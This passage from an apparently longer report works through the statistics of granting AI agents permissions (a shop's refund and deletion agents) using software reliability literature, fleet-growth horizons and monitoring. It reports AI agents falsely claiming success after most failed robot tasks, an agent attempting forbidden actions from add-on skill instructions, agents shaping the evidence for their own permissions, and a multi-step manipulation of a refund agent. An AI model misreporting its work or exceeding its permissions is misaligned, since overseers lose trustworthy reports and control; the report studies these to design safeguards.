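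The average number of approvals is high because the software resets the count after each rejection. Taneja and Weber conclude that this average is six to seven times the required number of clean trials, but they assume that the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate. In the third tier, an agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 347 approvals on average, compared with 965 for an agent at the tolerated rate.

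### The levels in IEC 61508

Engineers have used a similar ladder for safety equipment for much longer. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines four safety integrity levels by how rarely a protective function may fail. An annex lists how much failure-free operation would support each level for software that already exists. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures. These are for functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown:

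| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The numbers come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each range. For level 1, 300 demands without a failure put the upper bound on the failure probability at 1%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end, so it lists only 30 demands for a failure probability below 10%. Anyone who quotes a number of demands for a level should therefore say which end of the range it supports. The shop's 0.2% limit for large refunds falls within the level 2 range, and its 1,497 trials lie between the 300 required at the lenient end and the 3,000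 required at the strict end.

For functions that run continuously, the standard measures the required evidence in hours. Level 4 requires 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or about 342,000 years for a single copy. The table in Daniels and Tudor must have a misprint for level 1, because it requires 460,000 hours at 99% confidence but 3 million at 95%, and higher confidence should require more hours. The 99% figure should be 4.6 million.

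These figures are guidance and don't certify software by themselves. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that the standard sets no numerical reliability requirement for software. Its numbers apply to a whole safety function, which always includes some hardware. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records, and that this generally fails because the records don't meet the conditions behind the formula.

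### Where testing runs out

No practical amount of testing can show that a system's failure rate is very low. Civil aviation limits some catastrophic failures to less than one per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software meets such a requirement.

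They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the software and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* = *t*₀, this probability is one half, so software has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior can reduce the testing needed, but nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe before testing that the software will run that long.

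The other classic paper from 1993 is NASA's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy would wait over 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

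Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In the data Littlewood and Strigini give for a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The shop could also combine several imperfect systems, for example by having a second agent check each proposed deletion. If each agent was wrong about 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one deletion in 10,000. But both may misread the same ambiguous request. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, which failed together much more often than independence would predict. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, the shop would have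 to test the agents together, which takes as many trials as testing any other system for failures that rare.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that rarely has to act, but which engineers can test quickly, can build up a long record in a short time. If it handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 16 days. Account deletions partly fit this exception. The agent proposes one a day, but if a simulated deletion takes a minute, the shop could run 2,995 of them in 50 hours. The hard part is then making the simulations realistic and judging each result correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers let engineers simulate far more software tests of all kinds than 20 years earlier, so doubts about the test itself have become more important.

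They also reject the fixed numerical limit that other writers had attributed to them, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the available evidence. Daniels and Tudor are more sceptical and argue that statistical methods give overly optimistic predictions for software in general. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the Sizewell B reactor's shutdown software met its target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

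At Sizewell B, other protections made that target sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini had recommended this approach in 1993: design the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however strong the evidence.

### Whether any record can justify an irreversible action

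Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, would let good performance widen an AI agent's permissions only up to a ceiling that the user sets at the start. If the agent's proposed permissions are *P* and the ceiling is *B*, it receives only the actions in both sets, *P* ∩ *B*. However well the agent performs, only a new grant from the user can replace *B*.

Zhang and Zhang give two main reasons for putting a fixed ceiling on an agent's permissions. First, a record of competent work doesn't show that the agent can resist manipulation. For example, a shop can't learn much from a thousand honest deletion requests about how its agent would respond to a customer who tries to get someone else's account deleted. Second, the agent may help to produce the evidence in its favour, such as test results and logs, which would give it some control over its own permissions. A fixed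 ceiling lets the user limit the damage without trusting that evidence. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can never exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every protected action and correctly identifies its effects. They do not measure how often agents would exceed their permissions without such a monitor.

This argument is strong against a counter that automatically unlocks deletions after enough successes. It is weaker against a manager who grants the permission after examining independent evidence, since Zhang and Zhang allow a new grant from the user. In the shop, clerks judge the trials and the agent cannot edit the record.

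Others would never allow certain actions without approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends every irreversible action to a person, however confident the agent is. Taneja and Weber defend their last tier by arguing that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". That is true, but it doesn't mean the tolerated failure rate must be zero. Clerks also delete wrong accounts sometimes, so a shop that tolerated no errors could not let them delete accounts either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has a more defensible rule, which keeps an action under review when the consequences of a mistake exceed what the record can justify. The break-even formula leads to the same policy when the harm is so large that the shop could never collect enough trials.

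A ceiling has drawbacks too. Zhang and Zhang concede that a low ceiling interrupts useful work and that how high to set it is a policy question. Taneja and Weber tested an agent with 53 add-on skills whose instructions included an action from the tier that is never promoted. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the skills, and the software stopped it every time. Most of the attempts involved running code from the internet, in some cases just to install ordinary software. The skills were chosen to test the barrier, so the share that lead to such attempts would be lower in normal work.

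A ceiling that covers frequent actions can also weaken the review it depends on, because it encourages the reflexive approvals described earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts sending emails and making purchases as irreversible, so if a shop followed its rule strictly, someone would have to approve every email to a customer.

### Account deletion

For account deletions, a ceiling costs the shop very little. At one deletion a day, review costs $2 a day, so removing it would save at most $730 a year. If a wrong deletion does $5,000 of harm, mostly to the customer, the break-even failure rate is 0.04%. The shop would need 7,488 clean deletions, which would take more than 20 years, to show with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is no higher than that. Even the expected-loss rule requires 2,498, or almost seven years' worth. A single wrong deletion would also cancel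 nearly seven years of savings. The shop should therefore keep the reviewer, even if enough evidence could in principle justify automating an irreversible action.

When an error would have more serious consequences, the review should also be harder to do without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking reviewers to predict what an action will affect, find the way to undo it and locate the evidence for it before they see the answer. This would be too slow for 200 small refunds a day but is reasonable for one deletion.

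The shop could make promotion possible by having the agent only hide the account. The system would erase it 30 days later, and the customer could ask for it back before then. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automating software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". If restoring a hidden account costs $50 in staff time and inconvenience, the break-even rate rises to 4%, and the shop needs 74 clean trials, which would take about two and a half months.

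That calculation assumes that every affected customer notices in time. If one in ten does not, and permanently loses the account, the average harm is 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $545. The break-even rate falls to 0.37%, and the requirement rises to 815 clean trials, or more than two years. The shop should therefore find out how many customers respond to a warning that they are about to lose their account before it relies on the 30 days.

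## Limiting how much the system may do before the next decision

An agent with a low failure rate can still be almost certain to fail at least once during a month of work. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.5% of small refunds wrong, well below the 4% break-even rate. If it pays 1,000 refunds without review, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the average number of errors is five.

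| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 200 actions (one day) | In 1,000 actions (five days) | In 6,000 actions (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 45% |

The shop therefore has to limit how many refunds the agent handles before the next decision, as well as its failure rate. For small refunds, it can set a failure budget, the number of failures it will accept in that period. Suppose the budget is ten wrong refunds, or $500. An agent with a failure rate right at the 1% limit makes ten errors in 1,000 refunds on average, but it would exceed the budget about 42% of the time. To be 95% sure of staying within the budget, the shop should allow only about 620 refunds, or three days' work.

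When even one failure is too many, the limits are much tighter. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 actions below 5%, the failure rate must be below 0.0051%, or about one in 19,500. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 58,404 trials without a failure. That is about 58 clean trials for each future action, and the ratio is the same however many actions are planned. The calculation requires so many trials because it assumes that the failure rate is as high as the upper bound, whereas a forecast requires fewer.

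### Forecasting a run of actions

Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next trial fails after *n* clean trials is 1/(*n* + 2). The same method gives the chance that the next *m* trials are all clean:

∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 300 clean refunds, the probability that the agent completes the next *m* without an error is 301/(301 + *m*). This is 50% for the next 301 refunds, but it stays above 95% only for the next 15, which arrive in less than two hours. In general, a clean record supports 95% confidence of no errors over a further run about a nineteenth as long.

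A forecast is of little use unless it states how many demands it covers. In the reactor example, 4,602 demands without a failure support 99.0% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. Salako and Muhammad apply the same record to longer periods, and the confidence falls to 90.2% for the next 500 demands and 82.2% for the next 1,000.

They also extend their worst-case calculation to applications that can accept a few future failures. Under the uniform prior, the chance of more than *r* failures in the next *m* trials is a product of *r* + 1 fractions:

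*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) × (*m* − 1)/(*n* + *m*) × (*m* − 2)/(*n* + *m* − 1) × …

The table shows how much work the shop could allow after 300 clean refunds if it wants a 95% chance of staying within its budget.

| Failures in the budget | Largest exposure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 176 |
| 5 | 467 |
| 10 | 966 |

If the shop accepts one failure instead of none, the permission can last about five and a half times as long. For large refunds, the shop needed 1,497 trials without a failure to show that the agent met the break-even rate. That record supports 78 more refunds with no failure, or 431 with at most one. At ten refunds a day, the shop could use the limit of 431 to grant the permission for six weeks, then decide again.

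Refunds issued without prior review add to the system's record only if someone judges them later. If staff check a random tenth of the 431 refunds, the shop gains 43 trials.

### The confidence horizon

Developers of self-driving cars often start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast such a fleet may grow. "Bootstrapping" here means that some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and if that operation is safe, it justifies more. Their central quantity is the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation over which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit.

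The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what they can defend. Here the assessor states a single probability, *P*, that the system has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap. Physical breakdowns and other drivers' recklessness don't count as design faults.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) had already found the least favourable prior for this belief in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. It puts the remaining probability, 1 − *P*, on a single failure rate *q*. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is then

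[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The assessor uses the value of *q* that makes this smallest. That value is always intermediate, because a system with a very high failure rate would already have failed, and one with a tiny failure rate would probably survive the next *m* trials too.

The result is simple when the future period is as long as the past one. Let *x* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. With *m* = *n*, the expression becomes

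[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*²] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = √*P* ÷ (1 + √*P*), and at that point the expression equals 2*x*. The worst-case confidence is therefore

2√*P* ÷ (1 + √*P*)

For *P* = 0.9, this is 1.897 ÷ 1.949, or about 97.4%. If an assessor is 90% sure before testing that a system never fails, then after 300 clean trials they can be at least 97.4% sure that the next 300 will be clean. Confidence is lowest if a faulty system would fail 0.24% of the time, which gives it a 49% chance of passing the first 300 trials without a failure.

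The uniform prior gives only 50% for the same 300 trials. Most of the difference comes from the initial belief, which guaranteed at least 90% confidence over any period even before the first trial. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini suggest a rule of thumb in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*. If *P* is above 0.9 and the system has completed more than a tenth of its total demands without failure, confidence that it will complete the rest without failure is well above *P*. "Well above" overstates the increase when *P* is exactly 0.9 and the system has completed exactly a tenth of its demands, since the formula then gives 92.9%.

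### How a growing fleet uses up the horizon

For a given belief and required confidence, the horizon is a fixed multiple *k* of past operation. If the fleet size doesn't change, the same multiple applies to calendar time. With *k* = 5, two months without a mishap support ten more.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose vehicles join at a constant rate, so that total operation grows with the square of the time *t* since production began. The fleet can continue until its total operation is *k* + 1 times what it is now, which happens when the elapsed time has been multiplied by √(*k* + 1). The horizon in calendar time is therefore

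(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

With *k* = 5, a year without a mishap supports about 17 more months of operation for the growing fleet, compared with five years for a constant fleet. The production rate drops out of the formula because faster production speeds up both the collection of evidence and the rate at which the fleet uses it up.

The table, based on the figures of Bishop and colleagues, gives the belief *P* that each horizon requires.

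| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | In calendar time, with steady growth | *P* needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, the required belief is almost as high as the confidence it supports, so a claim about a period 100 times longer than the record depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

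A sudden expansion shortens the horizon. If a manufacturer doubles its production rate after five years, the horizon falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. If it quadruples the rate, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and does not recover until year eight.

The paper's main example is a vehicle for a restricted site such as a mine or factory. Five vehicles run for 24 months (120 vehicle-months) without a mishap. With a 92% belief, the horizon at 95% confidence is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

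The 95% applies to each decision separately. At the outset, an assessor with a 92% belief can be only 92% confident that the fleet will never have a mishap, so the repeated decisions together may carry an 8% risk.

Software can spread much faster than vehicles. If the refund agent's supplier installs it in 99 more shops overnight, the number of actions allowed before the next decision, which would have lasted the first shop 100 days, will run out in one day. The limit should therefore apply to the total number of actions by all copies of the agent, and any large expansion should require a new decision first.

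Regulators have used cruder limits of the same kind. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* has five stages, each with limits on things like fleet size, area and operating hours, and operators advance by meeting safety standards. RAND describes a US exemption that allowed sales of up to 2,500 cars a year that didn't meet federal safety standards. The industry wanted a cap of up to 100,000, and a fleet 40 times as large would reach any horizon 40 times as fast.

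### Whether an AI agent could be free of faults

The 97.4% figure depends on a 90% belief that the system never fails. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two kinds of evidence for such a belief. The same organisation may have built similar products that proved free of faults, or its checks may be known to catch a very high share of faults. Neither kind is conclusive, because nobody can be certain that an earlier product had no faults or that a check found them all. Even expensive verification can miss a serious fault. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

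Bishop and colleagues consider the belief plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close. They don't expect it to hold for a car's main driving functions, which are complex and rely on machine learning. It is just as hard to defend for the refund agent's reading of complaints. But the shop could defend it for the payment system's $50 limit, which is a single comparison that engineers can check. After 300 days without an oversized payment, the shop could be 97.4% confident of another 300 days without one, though this confidence wouldn't extend to other kinds of failure.

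A weaker belief, such as that the failure rate is probably at most some small value *s*, is easier to defend. But the worst-case confidence that the next *m* actions will all be clean can then never exceed (1 − *s*)ᵐ. If the shop claims a failure rate of at most 0.1%, no record can support 95% confidence that more than 51 further refunds, about six hours' work, will all be clean.

This limit matters less when *s* is extremely small. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, the decision maker is 80% confident that a car will cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. Even at the maximum accident rate, the chance of an accident in 100 vehicle-months is only 1%, so the paper treats the rate as zero for this early period. An 80% belief and a 90% confidence requirement give *k* = 3. One car runs in the first month, three in the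 second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, enough to run the nine cars for another 4.3 months. To use the same approximation for 1,000 refunds, the shop would need evidence that the agent fails at most once in 100,000.

A single mishap ends the calculation because it disproves the belief that the system never fails. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning. Later, though, even an acceptable car will have accidents. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can regain any confidence after a failure only if they had also stated beliefs about several ranges of non-zero failure rates.

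A refund agent reaches that later stage within days. Even if it fails only 0.1% of the time, it has a 50% chance of making at least one error in its first 693 small refunds. The shop should therefore use a failure budget for refunds and keep the confidence horizon for simple safeguards that should never fail.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in a talk called *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that building confidence in self-driving cars this way exposes other road users to undue risk. Koopman objects to expanding fleets according to miles driven, to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and to gradual releases of software updates. The talk's slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that "safety testing" without a driver is itself unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

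The objection is strongest at the start of the process. The horizon is a multiple of past operation, so it is zero before the system has operated. In the test-car example, only the 80% belief supports the first car's first month, although the decision maker requires 90%. If the belief is wrong, the evidence may come from harm to pedestrians who never agreed to the test.

Koopman would instead base confidence on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a related approach in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Before release, the developer does as much testing as is feasible and shows that it followed sound engineering practice. After release, it tracks indicators tied to claims in the safety case, including near misses, and corrects problems before they cause accidents.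 The developer also needs a safety culture that doesn't treat later updates as an excuse for weak initial work.

One claim about the refund agent might be that it almost never tries to pay more than $50, with the payment limit as a backup. If the log records ten blocked attempts a week, that claim is wrong. The shop learns this before it loses any money, while the count of wrong payments is still zero.

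A safety case can also be wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, but thinks it could fail once in 1,000 if the safety case is wrong. As in the earlier worst-case calculations, the 1% doubt accounts for almost all of the risk, which is about one in 100,000 for the next demand, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. A stronger claim with the same doubt would barely change this risk, but operation without accidents reduces it. In another of their examples, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, and it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the worst-case risk down to one in 10,000. A small initial fleet exposes fewer people while the developer finds out whether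 the safety case is wrong.

Koopman and Wagner consider a hypothetical developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests, and conclude that even this would leave too much uncertainty about rare events. They therefore accept release under uncertainty, including small pilots, if the developer has good reason to expect acceptable safety at that scale. Bishop and colleagues (2022) also require prior confidence from verification and simulation. The two groups still disagree about how much a clean pilot should count as a reason to expand.

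Another defence of trial release is that the operator can stop it. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post on testing robot cars, proposes tracking the cars closely and withdrawing them if incidents are too frequent. The operator would very quickly withdraw a car that fell far below the safety goal. This would limit the number of victims, but the first would be harmed before the withdrawal.

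The shop can answer this objection better than carmakers can, because a clerk can read a complete refund proposal before any money moves. The agent therefore builds its first record while a person can still stop its mistakes. A safety driver has seconds to react, and once the driver intervenes, nobody knows for certain what the car would have done. The objection applies to the shop from the day it removes the clerk, and more strongly to deletions than to refunds, because customers bear most of the harm from deletions.

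### Dangerous tasks that take several steps

A limit on the number of actions can also keep an agent from completing a dangerous task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), the analysis of milestone tests described earlier, uses published tests of two older Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, as its example. Neither model passed any of a task's four milestones in ten unaided tries at each milestone. The original evaluators' 97.5% upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one full run was below one in 2,700.

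That bound covers a single run, but a deployed agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts an agent can make while keeping the total risk of completion below 1%, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of passing each milestone. The probability of forty unsuccessful attempts is then (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. At 97.5% confidence, we can rule out any *p* that makes this probability less than 2.5%, so *p* is at most 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. This limit also holds if the chances differ between milestones, because their product is largest when all four are 8.8%.

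If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Among *B* attempts, such a run can begin in only *B* − 3 places, so the risk is at most

(*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, the figure given earlier. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes, with any number of failures between them. At 8.8% per milestone, the risk is 0.8% over ten attempts and 1.2% over eleven, so the 1% limit allows ten attempts. Over 169 attempts, the agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time. With even one checkpoint halfway through, the paper's general formula guarantees the 1% limit for only 20 attempts.

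Evaluators need more clean results if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, and the gap widens with the number of attempts. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, they would need about 1,200 clean results if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

AI agents often keep their progress between sessions. An agent that obtains a password in one session may save it in a file and use it in the next. A fraudster who manipulates the refund agent can keep progress too. The fraudster might need the agent to reveal an order number, skip the identity check, change the contact address and approve the refund. Even if the agent forgets each conversation, the fraudster remembers the order number, and the new address stays in the database. To get the longer limit, the shop would have to undo all such progress after a failed attempt,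 for example by restoring the old address and requiring a new identity check. If it can't, it should use the limit of ten.

The assumption noted earlier, that an agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test, fails if the agent learns from its failures. It also fails if the same hidden cause affects success at several milestones. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of knowing a trick that gets it past every milestone, and always fails without the trick. Tests on fresh copies would show a 10% success rate at each of two milestones. If attempts were independent, an agent that keeps its progress would complete both milestones in two attempts 1% of the time, but the real figure is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also exclude shortcuts around the milestones, and they cite earlier research showing that milestone tests can understate how often an agent completes the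 whole task.

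## Why clean trials can overstate reliability

After 299 clean refunds, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 1%. This bound is correct only if clerks find every failure, the trials are independent, and the agent will face the same conditions after promotion as before. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true bound can be several times higher for the same clean record.

### The reviewer's part in the record

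The simplest mistake is to count only the refunds the shop paid. Suppose the agent gets 5% of its proposals wrong and clerks stop 90% of the wrong ones. Then only about 0.5% of paid refunds are wrong. A test on 299 paid refunds would pass this agent 21% of the time, even if later checks found every wrong payment. After promotion, its failure rate would be 5%. Better clerks make this record more misleading, because they remove more of the agent's errors from it.

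Taneja and Weber concede that their own permission software has this problem. It counts actions that a person approved, but promotion then removes that person, so a clean run may be evidence of the reviewer's reliability rather than the agent's. They know of no way to solve it using the approval log alone.

A clean payment record may overstate the agent's reliability if the clerk often rejects or corrects its proposals. The shop's definition sheet addresses this by requiring that each original proposal be judged by what would have happened without the clerk. Even then, the clerk sees the agent's answer before forming an opinion and can easily accept a wrong amount that looks plausible.

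Shadow mode avoids this. The agent writes a proposal that has no effect, and a clerk handles the same complaint without seeing the proposal. Staff then compare the two answers and send every disagreement to a second clerk. The shop can collect 299 comparisons for small refunds in a day and a half. Agreement is strong evidence that the agent is right, but not proof, because the agent and the clerk may misread the policy the same way.

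Shadow mode is less informative when the agent's action would have changed what happened next. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done, and sometimes how other drivers would have responded. Their answer depends on the model they use. A refund complaint that arrives in one message is easier to assess, because a clerk can work out the correct refund. But if the agent would have asked the customer a question that the clerk didn't ask, nobody knows how the customer would have replied.

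### Failures that nobody finds

When the shop judges every proposal, the errors that clerks miss count as clean trials. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and clerks catch a share *d* of failures, the agent appears to fail at a rate of *d* × *p*. The upper bound on the true rate is therefore the ordinary bound divided by *d*.

| Share of failures that clerks find | Upper bound after 299 apparently clean trials | Apparently clean trials needed for a 1% limit |
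|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | 2,202 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. The table shows that the ordinary bound needs only a small correction when reviewers are reasonably attentive, but is almost meaningless when they are inattentive.

A clean record contains no information about *d*, so the shop has to measure it separately. It can do this by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into the clerks' queue, after making sure that the payment system will not pay them. If clerks find 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *d* is 90%. But 50 is a small sample, so the shop can be 95% confident only that *d* is at least 80%.

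The bounds on the failure rate and *d* can each be wrong 5% of the time. To be 95% confident in the combined result, the shop can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. The failure-rate bound for 299 clean trials is then 1.23% and the lower bound on *d* is 78%, so the corrected failure-rate bound is 1.23% ÷ 0.78, or about 1.6%.

Planted errors can make clerks look more reliable than they are. Invented mistakes are often cruder than real ones, a problem the shop can reduce by reusing real errors that clerks missed the first time. Clerks who find several errors a day may also start to look harder, and planting only a few a day reduces this effect.

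Some failures leave no trace that a clerk could find. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, the refund may look correct to everyone who reviews it. For such errors, the chance of detection, *d*, is zero, and no number of clean trials can bound the error rate. The shop needs another source of evidence, such as delivery records or a bank's later report.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for review. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that controlled a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. One task was to sort coloured cubes into boxes, one of which had a nearly invisible lid. On two tasks where failures were hard to see, agents claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. If the agents' claims had been the only check on those tasks, *d* would have been 15%.

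In 69% of the false claims by the two strongest models, the agent had noticed an anomaly, such as an arm that stopped too early, and explained it away. Telling Claude Opus 5.5, one of these models, to verify every goal before finishing raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it about the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%. A self-check therefore helps little when the agent is wrong about what could have failed.

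Even when reviewers notice every failure, a log that omits a failure's type can make a system look better than it should. In one example from the August 2026 study by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. Regaining the lost confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the calculation accounts for the type of failure, roughly a thousand times as many as when it ignores the type.

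If a failure's type is missing, one recommended method is to repeat the calculation for every type it could have been and report the lowest confidence. This method does not account for unnoticed failures or wrong labels, so it doesn't replace planted errors.

### Trials that resemble each other

Ten complaints about the same faulty kettle test much the same decision ten times. Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, *ρ*. At 0, the outcome of one trial gives no information about the others in its group. At 1, the whole group succeeds or fails together. For *n* trials in groups of *m*, a standard formula gives the number of independent trials that the record is worth:

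*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 300 trials in 30 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55.

| Within-group correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if all 300 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

For a clean record, the formula gives a cautious bound, close to the worst case for a given correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the worst case occurs when failures tend to arrive five or six at a time. The beta-binomial, another common model, would give a bound of 3.4% at that correlation. The corrections for correlation and missed failures multiply, so if clerks also find only 80% of failures, the formula's 5.3% bound rises to 6.7%.

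When trials are correlated, failures tend to cluster by product, customer or day. A clean record has no failures, so it can't reveal this correlation, and the shop must estimate it from older records or repeated tests. Without such evidence, the shop can count each group as a single trial, which gives the result in the table's last row.

LEAF gives an estimate of how similar the results of repeated tests of the same case are. Xie and colleagues took failed robot attempts and gave new copies of the agent different amounts of information about what had gone wrong. They repeated each run, and the two runs had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs (90%) for Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 (72%) for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

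Even unrelated runs would match about 65% of the time for Opus and 57% for Sonnet, given how often each model succeeded at each level of information. The observed match rates are higher, which implies correlations of roughly 0.7 for Opus and 0.4 for Sonnet. At a correlation of 0.7, ten runs of each of 30 tasks would provide about as much information as 40 independent trials. If none of those runs failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 7%.

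Xie and colleagues correctly present the matches as a sign that their results are reproducible. But the same consistency means that a rerun adds little information about the failure rate. The figures come from a small set of difficult robot tasks that the agents had already failed once, so they may not apply to refunds. Still, a developer who can do 300 test runs will usually learn more from 300 different complaints than from 30 complaints run ten times each.

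### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

The formula needs a value for the correlation, but an assessor may have only a slight suspicion that the trials are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022) examine how much this suspicion matters in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In their model, the chance that a trial fails depends on whether the previous one failed. The assessor states a probability that the trials are positively correlated, meaning failures tend to follow failures. The rest of the method is conservative Bayesian inference.

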